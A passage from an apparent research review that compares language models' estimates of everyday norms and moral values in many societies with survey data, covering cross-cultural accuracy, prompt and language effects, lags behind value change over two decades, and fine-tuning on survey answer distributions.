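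A model can do well on the first measure with no knowledge of individual societies, because people everywhere agree about many of the scenarios. Suppose the worldwide average ratings of the scenarios have a standard deviation of 1, and each society departs from those averages by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that predicts the correct worldwide averages for every society would reach a correlation within each society of 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.89, but its estimates would contain no information about cultural differences, and its spread ratio between societies would be zero. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an article about the survey, attributes the worldwide agreement to shared concerns, such as avoiding harm to others and keeping one's dignity in formal situations.

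Within a society, the models' estimates varied across scenarios at least a third more than the survey averages did, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. They exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable acts but understated how much societies differ.

The models were also generally stricter than the respondents, as the negative offsets in the table show. This strictness matters for the comparison with individuals, which Eriksson and colleagues repeated. The version of GPT-5 that had beaten nearly all the Americans came closer to the average than 55% of respondents in a typical society, ranging from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the smallest offset, beat 82% of respondents on average. The drop from the American results can't be attributed to the change of society alone, because the scenarios, the rating scale and the type of respondent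 also changed.

### Differences both too small and too large

The calibration rule for spread ratios implies that GPT-5's estimates would be more accurate if its differences between societies shrank to about 55% of their size, and less accurate if they doubled. Under this rule, the best spread ratio equals the cross-cultural correlation, which is 0.27. The actual ratio is 0.49, and 0.27 divided by 0.49 is about 0.55.

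The same rough calculation for all four models appears below. A model that gave every society the correct worldwide average would have an error of 1.

| Model | Best rescaling of differences | Squared error now | Squared error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

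For three of the models, naming the society improved on the worldwide average by at most 2%. The differences Claude Opus 4.6 estimated between societies were, on balance, no more accurate than assuming no differences. Gemini's estimates were more informative.

These figures are rough because they use averages over 150 scenarios to describe one typical scenario and leave out the models' overall strictness. Sampling error in the survey also makes the models look a little worse than they are. After correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers, Eriksson and colleagues put GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation at 0.32 and its spread ratio at 0.54. The rescaling factor then becomes 0.59, which leads to the same conclusion.

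An earlier study of broad values, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), similarly found that the models' answers for different countries lay close together, near the middle of nearly all six scales.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models ranked the behaviours similarly. The calibration rule would therefore allow a much wider spread for kissing than for talking. Shrinking every difference by the same factor would discard useful information.

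Respondents also said what a person who objected to each act would find wrong with it. The models tracked differences between societies better where "vulgar" made up a larger share of these moral complaints. The correlation was about 0.5 across the 150 scenarios, after allowing for how much societies differed on each one. Acts that people called inconsiderate or senseless showed no comparable link. The behaviours that models handled well were also not simply those that people disapproved of most or disagreed about most.

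Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which gives models more to learn from. People plausibly write more about where couples may kiss in public than about where it is odd to read a newspaper. But the researchers did not examine the training text, and 15 behaviours are too few to rule out other explanations. The kissing results also exclude Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where the survey omitted those questions.

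### Development and unusual norms

The models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Even after Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall offset, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Two other features of those societies explain most of this pattern, although it looks like the result of having more training text from rich countries.

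The norms of more developed societies were closer to the average of all the others, and their ratings varied more from one scenario to the next. Ratings that vary less produce larger errors because the models exaggerate contrasts. If a model estimates +2 for one act and −2 for another, each estimate is off by 0.5 points in a society with averages of +1.5 and −1.5, but by 1.5 points in a society with averages of +0.5 and −0.5. The model has put the acts in the right order in both cases.

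When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both features, the link with development disappeared for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and became weak for GPT-5 and Gemini. The adjustment can't fully separate the causes, because development and the variation in ratings were strongly correlated (0.71). A society's average ratings may also vary little partly because of how people there use rating scales.

Another result suggests that the models do not capture Western norms in more detail than other norms. Eriksson and colleagues measured how fully the estimates reproduced each society's differences from the average across all societies, with 1 meaning complete reproduction. GPT-5 scored 0.25 in the West, 0.25 in Africa and 0.38 in Asia, and none of the four models scored higher in the West than in Africa. The errors for Western societies are therefore probably smaller mostly because those societies'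 norms are close to what the models predict for every society.

### When no society is named

The models have a Western default. When Eriksson and colleagues asked for ratings without naming a society, three models gave answers closest to those they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its answers for Australia, with the United States second.

However, the default answers were not especially close to Americans' survey answers. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close their actual norms were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The default therefore resembles the model's estimates for the United States more than it resembles what Americans said. A user who doesn't name a country may get something like the model's answer for the United States, but can't assume that it accurately reflects American norms.

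Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found a similar default with a different method. They collected 80 film plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People from each country and GPT-4o wrote rules of thumb inspired by the plots, in the format of *Social Chemistry 101*. Other people from the same countries then judged the rules.

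They found GPT-4o's rules about as accurate as the human ones, apart from a small deficit for China, but less specific to the culture. A rule that nearly everyone accepts will rarely be wrong about China or Iran. The within-society correlation also hides this weakness. Adding a cultural background to the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already revealed where they were set.

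Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and asked the model to rate rules, either with no cultural background or as a person from one of the four countries. They compared the distributions of ratings using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The ratings given with no cultural background were closest to the American ones (0.12), followed by the Iranian (0.20), Indian (0.24) and Chinese (0.33).

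The model's ratings also contained stereotypes that were mostly absent from the written rules. Chinese annotators moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but the model, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone, but the Iranian annotators' answers varied considerably. A model can exaggerate some differences between countries even if its estimates vary too little overall.

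Liu and colleagues selected these examples from rules likely to involve stereotypes, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. Many of the annotators lived in English-speaking countries, and their views may differ from those of people who never left China or Iran.

### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, 2026) tested general moral values rather than specific acts. It measured concern for care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), 90,802 people in 48 countries rated moral statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old models, how the average person in each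 country would answer.

The models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Tests with Llama and Gemini models, and with a second theory of morality in 63 countries, gave similar results.

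The researchers interpret the pattern as stereotyping, since people also tend to credit their own group with more virtue than other groups. Narrow spread in the model's estimates could produce a similar pattern. If Nigerians express more moral concern than Canadians on average, a model that gives both countries something close to the world average will underestimate Nigeria and overestimate Canada, even without a stereotype of either country. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the errors remain after correcting for the narrow spread. In either case, the estimates cannot safely replace a survey, as Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

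A model can place every country too low on a scale and still rank the countries fairly well. The models' underestimates of purity therefore don't necessarily conflict with their success on kissing and flirting, even though researchers have linked vulgarity to concerns about purity.

### Are the results artefacts of the prompt?

A serious objection to all these studies is that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its full text. Neither change should matter, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts in answers often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation of human answers between countries.

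In another test, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The model ranked countries when it had to favour one, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. A study using only the first format would have reported a bias without finding that it depended on the answer options.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries would. Even after they optimised the prompt, the models' answers differed from human answers, on average, 1.94 times as much as human answers differed between countries. Part of the difference between models and humans may come from comparing a model's choice of one option with a national average, which is usually less extreme.

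The objection applies more strongly to some findings than to others. Most of Khan and colleagues' tests measured a model's own preferences, which may not be stable. Eriksson and colleagues asked models for a survey average, which is a matter of fact. If a change of format raises a model's ratings by the same amount for every society, it changes the offset but not the cross-cultural correlation or the spread ratio, which depend only on differences between societies. The finding that models are too strict is therefore more vulnerable. Khan and colleagues warn against concluding that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

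Eriksson and colleagues tested two other versions of their prompt on 30 scenarios in all 90 societies. In one, they asked directly how appropriate the act was in the named society, without mentioning survey respondents. In the other, they used a scale from 0 to 100. Across all three versions, including the original, the models' spread ratios ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 and their cross-cultural correlations from 0.21 to 0.33. The direct question produced somewhat wider differences in every model, but no version came close to the human spread.

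The original prompt also had a typing error, a missing space before each scenario. Eriksson and colleagues corrected it in a second round of questions on 26 societies, which they also used to make a comparison with norms twenty years earlier, and the correlations hardly changed. That round showed that the spread ratio depends on the number of queries. GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.53 when the researchers averaged five answers to the original prompt and about 0.64 when they averaged two. Random variation between a model's answers can look like differences between societies, so part of the already narrow spread is noise.

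### Asking in the local language

The survey respondents answered in local languages, while the main prompts were in English. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's questionnaire. The cross-cultural correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The spread ratio rose more, from 0.41–0.47 in English to 0.58–0.82 in the questionnaire languages.

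Estimates with a wider spread were not always more accurate. For Gemini, the spread ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.58 and the correlation from 0.30 to 0.43, so its squared error fell from 0.94 to 0.84 by the same rough calculation as before. For Claude Opus 4.6, the spread ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so its squared error increased from 0.97 to about 1.2.

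Asking a model about each society in its own language can create differences that have nothing to do with norms. If a model gives higher ratings in Turkish than in German, its estimates for Turkey and Germany will differ even if people in both countries hold the same norms. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four languages. GPT-5.4's spread ratio rose from 0.36 in English to 0.75 when the question about each country was in its own language. When the questions about all four countries were in the same language, the average ratio was no higher than in English, so the extra spread came from mixing languages. With mixed languages, the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Gemini matched the real differences better, but the gains were only about as large as their standard errors. GPT-5 and Claude showed no gain.

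Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test, because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model's estimates fully reproduced the difference between the two countries, the slope of the estimated difference against the actual one would be 1. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so none of the models reproduced the difference in either language. This is only one pair of countries, but it shows why translation is a limited remedy, since a prompt in Arabic narrows the range of societies a question might be about but does not distinguish among them.

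The study of moral values had a similar result. According to Dolan, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations when prompted in those languages.

### Are the survey samples to blame?

Alternatively, the models may have been right about whole societies and the survey wrong, since on average 70% of a society's respondents were students and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, and compared its estimates with the students' answers in 54 societies. The cross-cultural correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. Specifying students changed GPT-5's estimates considerably but barely brought them closer to the students' answers.

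That test can't rule out that respondents who joined through email, social media or survey companies differed from their compatriots in ways unrelated to being students. But on questions that representative surveys also cover, the differences between countries were similar in both kinds of sample, with correlations of 0.73 for valuing freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. Random sampling error was also too small to explain the result, since a model that predicted the true averages exactly would still have reached a cross-cultural correlation of about 0.90. A representative survey of everyday norms could change the estimates for particular societies, but its results would have to differ greatly from these to make the models look accurate.

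### Missing knowledge or failed elicitation

The models may have performed poorly because they learned little about how norms differ between societies, or because the prompts don't draw out all they learned. Eriksson and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. Better prompts can help only with the second problem.

The low correlations mean that the estimates often put the wrong societies higher or lower, so poor numerical calibration can't be the whole explanation. A model that got the order and relative distances right but halved every difference would have a spread ratio of 0.5 and still have a cross-cultural correlation of 1.

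Local-language prompts raised the correlation for every model, so the English prompts had probably failed to elicit some of the models' knowledge. GPT-5 and Gemini, which produced intermediate reasoning before answering, also had higher correlations in the main test than the two models that did not, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to reasoning. Testing one model with and without reasoning would be more informative.

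Most of the error remained under every prompt, and the four models did well and badly on the same behaviours. Both results suggest that the models lack knowledge of some norms. If the training text rarely mentions how people in Algeria judge someone who reads a newspaper at a party, rewording the question will not supply that information. This evidence is indirect, because similar post-training methods could also cause the models to share gaps.

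A study of opinions about climate change in 125 countries suggests that models may rely little on their knowledge of particular countries. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, the models' accuracy depended almost entirely on a single number about each country that researchers supplied in the prompt. The models may lack knowledge of these countries, or they may neglect what they have learned when the prompt contains something easier to use.

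## Predicting how values change over two decades

Norms differ between years as well as between countries. For example, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) report in *ChronoCulture* that Canadians' answers to a survey question about abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but the language model Llama-3.3-70B predicted similar answers for both years. Such a change is a concept shift for a model whose input names the country but not the year. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether language models can follow these changes. One tracked countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and the other compared answers to single survey questions.

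### Forty countries on the cultural map

Daryani and colleagues used four waves of the World Values Survey, from about 1999 to 2023, and the 40 countries that had taken part at least three times. They gave four models the ten questions behind the map and asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. One version of the prompt described only "a population of adults", another named the country, and a third named the country and the survey year. The researchers asked each question ten times, averaged the estimates, and converted them to map positions the same way as the survey answers.

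| Measure | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to latest survey, nothing named | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Distance, country named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Distance, country and year named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Average lag (years) | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Countries where the latest survey is the closest | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
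| Share of real movement captured | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Timing score | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A model that put every country at the centre of the map would be wrong by 0.40 units on average. When the country was named, the four models were wrong by 0.15 to 0.24 on average. They placed Iran most accurately (0.09 on average) and Thailand least accurately (0.40). South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were also among the five worst. People write a great deal online in Korean, Japanese and Chinese, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain these errors.

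### The lag behind current values

Daryani and colleagues examined which period a model's answers resembled when the prompt gave no year. For each country, they found the survey closest to the model's placement, leaving out four countries whose positions had barely changed. The lag between that survey and the country's latest one averaged 4.5 to 7.0 years.

The lag is measured from the latest survey, not the present. Most of the latest surveys took place between 2017 and 2020, so a six-year lag means the answers best fit the early 2010s. Only a newer survey could show whether they also fit the 2026 population.

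The lag can't be negative, because there is no later survey for a model to resemble, so errors in a model's placement can only make it look out of date. Of the 36 countries, 14 had four surveys and 22 had three. If a survey were picked at random for each country, it would be the latest one 30% of the time, and the average lag would be 1.2 surveys. Claude's placements were closest to the latest survey for 36% of countries, and its average lag was 0.97 surveys, with a 95% interval that includes the 1.2 expected by chance. Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than chance, with lags of about 0.7 surveys.

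Average distances are better evidence that the models lean towards recent values. Gemini's placements were on average 0.16 from the latest surveys, 0.19 from the previous ones and 0.23 from those before that. Claude's were equally far from the latest two surveys (0.18) and further from older ones. No model was closer on average to an older survey than to the latest one.

The errors only partly fit the idea that the models are outdated. Nearly all the countries had become more secular and more self-expressive, so an outdated model should place them too low on both axes. Three of the models placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end, by about 0.05. But GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen also placed them too close to the self-expression end, by 0.04 to 0.12, exaggerating the result of the trend on that axis.

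### How far and when countries moved

When the years were named, the models usually predicted roughly the right direction of movement for each country. The angle between the predicted and actual movement from the first survey to the last was under 90° for 83% to 92% of the countries that had moved, and under 45° for 50% to 69%. In ten countries with a clear direction, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the models underestimated the distance, predicting a median of 45% to 68% of the actual movement. In the four countries that had barely moved, they predicted 1.2 to 1.8 times as much movement as the surveys recorded.

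A model that had learned the general trend but little about individual countries would underestimate large changes and overestimate small ones. If it predicted the average change for every country, its predictions would be too small for fast-changing countries and too large for stable ones. A share below 1 in countries chosen because their values clearly changed shows that the models had limited information about which countries changed most. Like a low spread ratio between societies, it is not necessarily a calibration error.

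Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to separate knowledge of a country's history from knowledge of the general trend. For each period between surveys, they took the cosine of the angle between the predicted and real movements, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They averaged these cosines, then matched the predicted movements to the wrong periods and averaged again.

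Suppose a country first becomes more secular and later becomes more self-expressive. A model that predicts those two steps in that order scores 1. If the researchers swap its steps, each one is at right angles to the real one and the score drops to 0. Another model predicts that the country moves diagonally in both periods, becoming more secular and more self-expressive by equal amounts. Each step is 45° off, so the model scores 0.71. Its score stays the same when the steps are swapped because they are identical, so only the first model has learned when each change happened.

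The timing score in the table is the score in the correct order minus the average score over shuffled orders. Gemini scored 0.40 in the correct order and 0.28 on average when shuffled, a significant difference. The difference was barely significant for Claude and not significant for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Qwen captured the largest share of the movement but showed no sign of having learned its timing. There is little to shuffle in countries with only two steps. In the 14 countries with three steps, the timing score rose to 0.20 for Gemini, 0.16 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, all significant, while Qwen's stayed near zero.

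The test can miss differences in how far a country moved, because a cosine measures only direction. If a country moved in one direction throughout but much faster in the 2010s, swapping the periods would leave the score unchanged, even for a model that had learned about the acceleration. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned how values changed than a high score is that it has.

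Reversals are a harder test because following the general trend gives the wrong answer. India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe each turned back on the map, by 129° to 169°. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's predicted path turned by at least 120° at the same survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. The models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases: Japan for Claude and GPT-5.5, Indonesia for GPT-5.5, and Jordan for Gemini. Claude's predicted path for Zimbabwe turned by 150°, close to the real 146°, but covered only 19% of the real distance.

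Without the distance requirement, the count rises to seven. Two steps in random directions would differ by at least 120° a third of the time, or in eight of 24 cases, so the sharp turns are little evidence that the models had learned about the reversals.

### Measuring change in a single question

A map position combines up to thirteen components, so changes in different questions can cancel out. Saha and colleagues kept the questions separate. They took 408 questions with ordered answers from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, and paired each country's oldest available answers with its newest. The resulting 10,360 pairs came from 72 countries and covered 1985 to 2022. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, what percentage of people chose each answer in each of the two years.

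The measure of change is the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, so that it runs from 0 to 1. One of the pairs concerns whether army rule is a good way to govern Bangladesh:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
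| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The differences add up to 75.6 percentage points, so the average answer moved 0.756 steps towards "very good". This is about 0.25 of the length of the three-step scale. Saha and colleagues classify a shift of 0.20 or more as very strong.

Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that asked models only for the most common answer would have recorded no change, even though support for army rule rose from 7% to 39%. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs whose answers had shifted. It can also change when opinion hardly does. Between 1987 and 1992, Americans' most common description of the conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance between the two years' answers was only 0.024.

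### Right direction, wrong size

Before testing for change, Saha and colleagues asked each model every question without specifying a year. They kept the 75% of question–country pairs for which the model came closest to the real answers from at least one survey. This removed many cases in which a model had learned too little about the country, and left 7,767 pairs per model.

The table shows the range across the six models. A prediction counts as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the real answers. The last two columns leave out pairs for which the model gave identical predictions for both years.

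| Real shift | Both years accurate | Both accurate if the undated prediction is reused | Identical predictions | Median share of change predicted | Median match in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 54–80% | 64–88% | – | – | – |
| Moderate (0.03–0.10) | 44–66% | 48–68% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| Strong (0.10–0.20) | 23–37% | 16–25% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
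| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10–20% | 0% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

A cosine again measures the match in direction, this time between two lists of differences like the last column for Bangladesh. After very strong shifts, the cosine was close to 1 for every model, so when the models predicted a change, the change was usually in the right direction. But the predicted change was 26% to 40% as large as the real one. Up to a third of the time, depending on the model, the prediction did not change at all.

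Predictions of direction improve as shifts grow partly because of sampling error. Survey sampling alone can produce a shift of 0.03, so the recorded direction of a small shift is often due to chance, and no model could predict it. The falling share doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the model either. Sorting pairs by how much opinion actually changed puts the surprising cases in the top group, and even a well-calibrated model would underestimate those.

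But the models' predictions for the two years were also often too similar, and calibration doesn't explain this. In 80% to 87% of the shifted pairs, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's answers than to the other's. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9% to 15% of these pairs. Where opinion had been stable, the models still predicted a change of more than 0.03 in 30% to 36% of cases.

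### Does naming the year help?

If models have learned about several periods but mix them together, naming the year should help. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey changed each model's average error by less than 0.01. That test could show only a small gain, because a country's name without a date already suggests the present, but the lag remained even when the year was named.

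Saha and colleagues could also test older years. Averaged over all pairs, naming a year made almost no difference or slightly increased the error, since it worsened about as many predictions as it improved. All six models did slightly worse with the year on stable and moderately shifted questions. In the table, reusing one undated answer (the static prediction) was also more accurate than asking about each year when little had changed.

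After very strong shifts, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 for every model. With GPT-5.4, it improved 64% of those predictions and worsened 29%. Naming the newer year brought no comparable gain. Adding a date therefore helps somewhat for questions about a past that differed greatly from the present, but it does little to correct an outdated picture of the present. Daryani and colleagues caution that models may contain historical information that a simple date in the prompt doesn't draw out.

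### Larger losses outside Western countries

When opinion was stable, the models did about equally well in different parts of the world. On questions from the World Values Survey, they were accurate for both years in 71% of stable pairs from Western countries, 72% from the Middle East and North Africa, and 73% from sub-Saharan Africa. For pairs with strong or very strong shifts, the figure was 35% for Western countries, 19% for sub-Saharan Africa, and 16% for both the Middle East and North Africa and for South and Southeast Asia.

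Larger shifts probably explain part of the gap for the Middle East and North Africa, where shifts averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 in Western countries. They explain less of the gap for South and Southeast Asia, where the average was 0.17. The gap was also much smaller on questions from the International Social Survey Programme, where the figures were 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% for the other regions with enough data.

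Models also did better on some subjects than others. After large shifts in opinion, they predicted the right direction for 94% of questions about family in the International Social Survey Programme, but for only about half of those about democracy, inequality and work. Democracy was one of the easiest subjects when opinion was stable.

Both patterns could plausibly arise because the models predict liberalisation by default. Such predictions would tend to be right for family life and for countries that followed the trend, but wrong for a case like growing support for army rule in Bangladesh. The regional results are consistent with this explanation, since the models correctly predicted the direction of 75% to 77% of large shifts in Western countries and Latin America but only 43% in sub-Saharan Africa. Saha and colleagues did not test the explanation, which would require comparing shifts that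 followed the trend with equally large ones that went against it.

### Everyday norms twenty years apart

Everyday norms have changed too, and the models estimated those changes even less accurately. In the supplement to their study of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues compared the 2023–2024 ratings with those from a 2000–2003 survey, using the 120 scenarios and 26 societies that the two had in common. They asked the same four models to estimate each society's average rating now and twenty years ago, averaged the real and estimated changes over the societies, and correlated the two sets of averages across scenarios.

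| Model | Correlation, all scenarios | Correlation without headphones | Direction correct without headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Guessing "more permissive" every time | – | – | 51% |

Ten of the scenarios involved listening to music on headphones, which became far more common between the surveys. Without these scenarios, the correlations for GPT-5 and Claude disappeared. These models had apparently learned that headphones had become more acceptable, but nothing measurable about how other everyday norms had changed. Gemini did better, but its estimated changes were far too small, rising by only 0.08 points for each point of real change when the headphones scenarios were excluded.

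The two surveys had different respondents and somewhat different questionnaires, so part of the recorded change may not be a change in norms. That would lower every model's correlation, but it can't easily explain why Gemini found a pattern that the others missed.

### Why older text may outweigh newer text

None of these studies examined the models' training text by date, so any explanation of the lag is an inference. The simplest is that a model learns about a country from text written over many years, much of it undated. If people's views change over those years and nothing in the text indicates when it was written, the best single prediction is an average over the periods.

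A model that averages over text from many years can lag behind changes in a country's values. Suppose the amount of text about a country grows by 15% a year, each text reflects the values of its own time, and values change at a steady pace. The average age of the text is then 1/0.15, or 6.7 years, so the model will describe the country as it was 6.7 years before the newest text. With growth of 25% a year, the lag would be four years, and if the same amount of text appeared every year for twenty years, it would be ten. The newest year can contribute more text than any other year and still contribute less than all the earlier years combined. The lag would be worse after a sudden change, such as a norm that collapses once enough people abandon it, because nearly all the text would describe the old norm.

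New writing can also reflect old values. Authors keep citing a 2006 survey for years, while a 2020 survey has had less time to be cited in books and articles.

Other factors bring models' answers closer to current values. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers to 75 questions with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, and found that the answers were closest to the latest wave. They suggest this is because the people who rate answers during post-training hold current views, and because the internet has more recent text than old text. However, they included only countries whose answers in the latest wave the models already matched relatively well, which favours that wave.

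Saha and colleagues, who did not choose pairs in this way, found only a weak preference for recent years. Undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases. For Llama-3.3-70B, when three or more surveys were available, the newest was closest 36% of the time, compared with the 31% expected if each survey were equally likely to be closest. This would fit if recent text and post-training moved predictions toward newer surveys while accumulated older text moved them toward older ones. But the age of the text can't fully explain the predictions, because the models tend to overestimate self-expression.

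### Why models know values better than everyday norms

The models in Daryani and colleagues' study separated countries much better than those in the study of everyday norms. Their spread ratios between countries were 0.65 to 1.09, depending on the model and the axis, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 for everyday norms. The differences they predicted were also more accurate. Placing every country at the centre of the map gives a typical error of 0.40. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24, which leaves roughly 15% to 35% of the squared error, compared with 91% to 100% for everyday norms. The two studies used different versions of the models, but a gap this large probably reflects the difference in task.

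Some of the gap is due to averaging. One axis of the map combines up to eight components and the other up to five. If a model's errors on eight components are equally large and unrelated, averaging them reduces the typical error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Averaging preserves differences that appear in all the components, such as those between religious and secular countries. Each everyday scenario was scored on its own, so its errors were not reduced in this way. Scoring models on single survey questions and on averages of several scenarios would show how much of the gap remains.

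Broad values may also be easier to infer than norms for everyday behaviour. A model that has learned how religious and wealthy a country is can reasonably guess its views on abortion or obedience, but those facts are little help in predicting whether people there accept reading a newspaper at a party. Among everyday behaviours, models did best on kissing and flirting, which are also the most closely tied to these broad values.

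Another possible reason, also an inference, is that the World Values Survey has been public for longer. Researchers and journalists have discussed its results for decades, and the map is widely reproduced. The survey of everyday norms appeared only in 2025, so models had far less opportunity to learn from its results or from discussion of them.

Two findings limit this explanation. First, the earlier survey of everyday norms appeared in 2011, but the models' cross-cultural correlations were only slightly higher for the societies and scenarios it shares with the new survey (0.26 to 0.39) than for the full set (0.23 to 0.33). Writers may have repeated that survey's general conclusions without its ratings of individual scenarios. Second, if the models had memorised the World Values Survey's tables, they should have given the right figures, including the reversals, when a year was named. They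 seem instead to have absorbed general descriptions of countries, which are often accurate about a country's values but vague about when it came to hold them.

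## Testing survey-trained models on countries left out of training

Prompts may draw out only part of what a language model has learned about a society, so researchers have also tried fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on survey questions paired with the answers people gave. They leave some countries out of this training and test the model on them to see whether the training helps beyond the countries it covers. However, as with everyday norms, a model can score well on a held-out country by learning only what most countries have in common.

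### Training on shares of answers

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on data from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. The training data covered answers from 46 countries to 150 questions on subjects such as trust, migration and corruption. One test set had eight African countries, and another had 11 countries with medium GDP, such as Peru, Thailand and Greece. Nigeria and Morocco were in both. The researchers also left 61 questions about politics out of training.

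Cao and colleagues ask a language model how someone from a named country would answer a question with lettered options. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they take the probabilities of the option letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and treat them as the predicted shares of people choosing each option.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares p and the predicted shares q:

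loss = Σ p log(p/q)

The loss is zero when the predicted shares match the actual ones, and it is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Predicting 50% yes gives a loss of 0.08, while predicting 90% yes gives a loss of 0.15, although both are wrong by 20 points. If the model can't distinguish between countries, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of the countries' shares, as in the example of two groups with pooled judgments.

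### The random-country control

Fine-tuning greatly improved the predictions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained as an assistant, for the African countries on familiar questions. Their similarity to the real answers, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, rose from 0.650 to 0.881.

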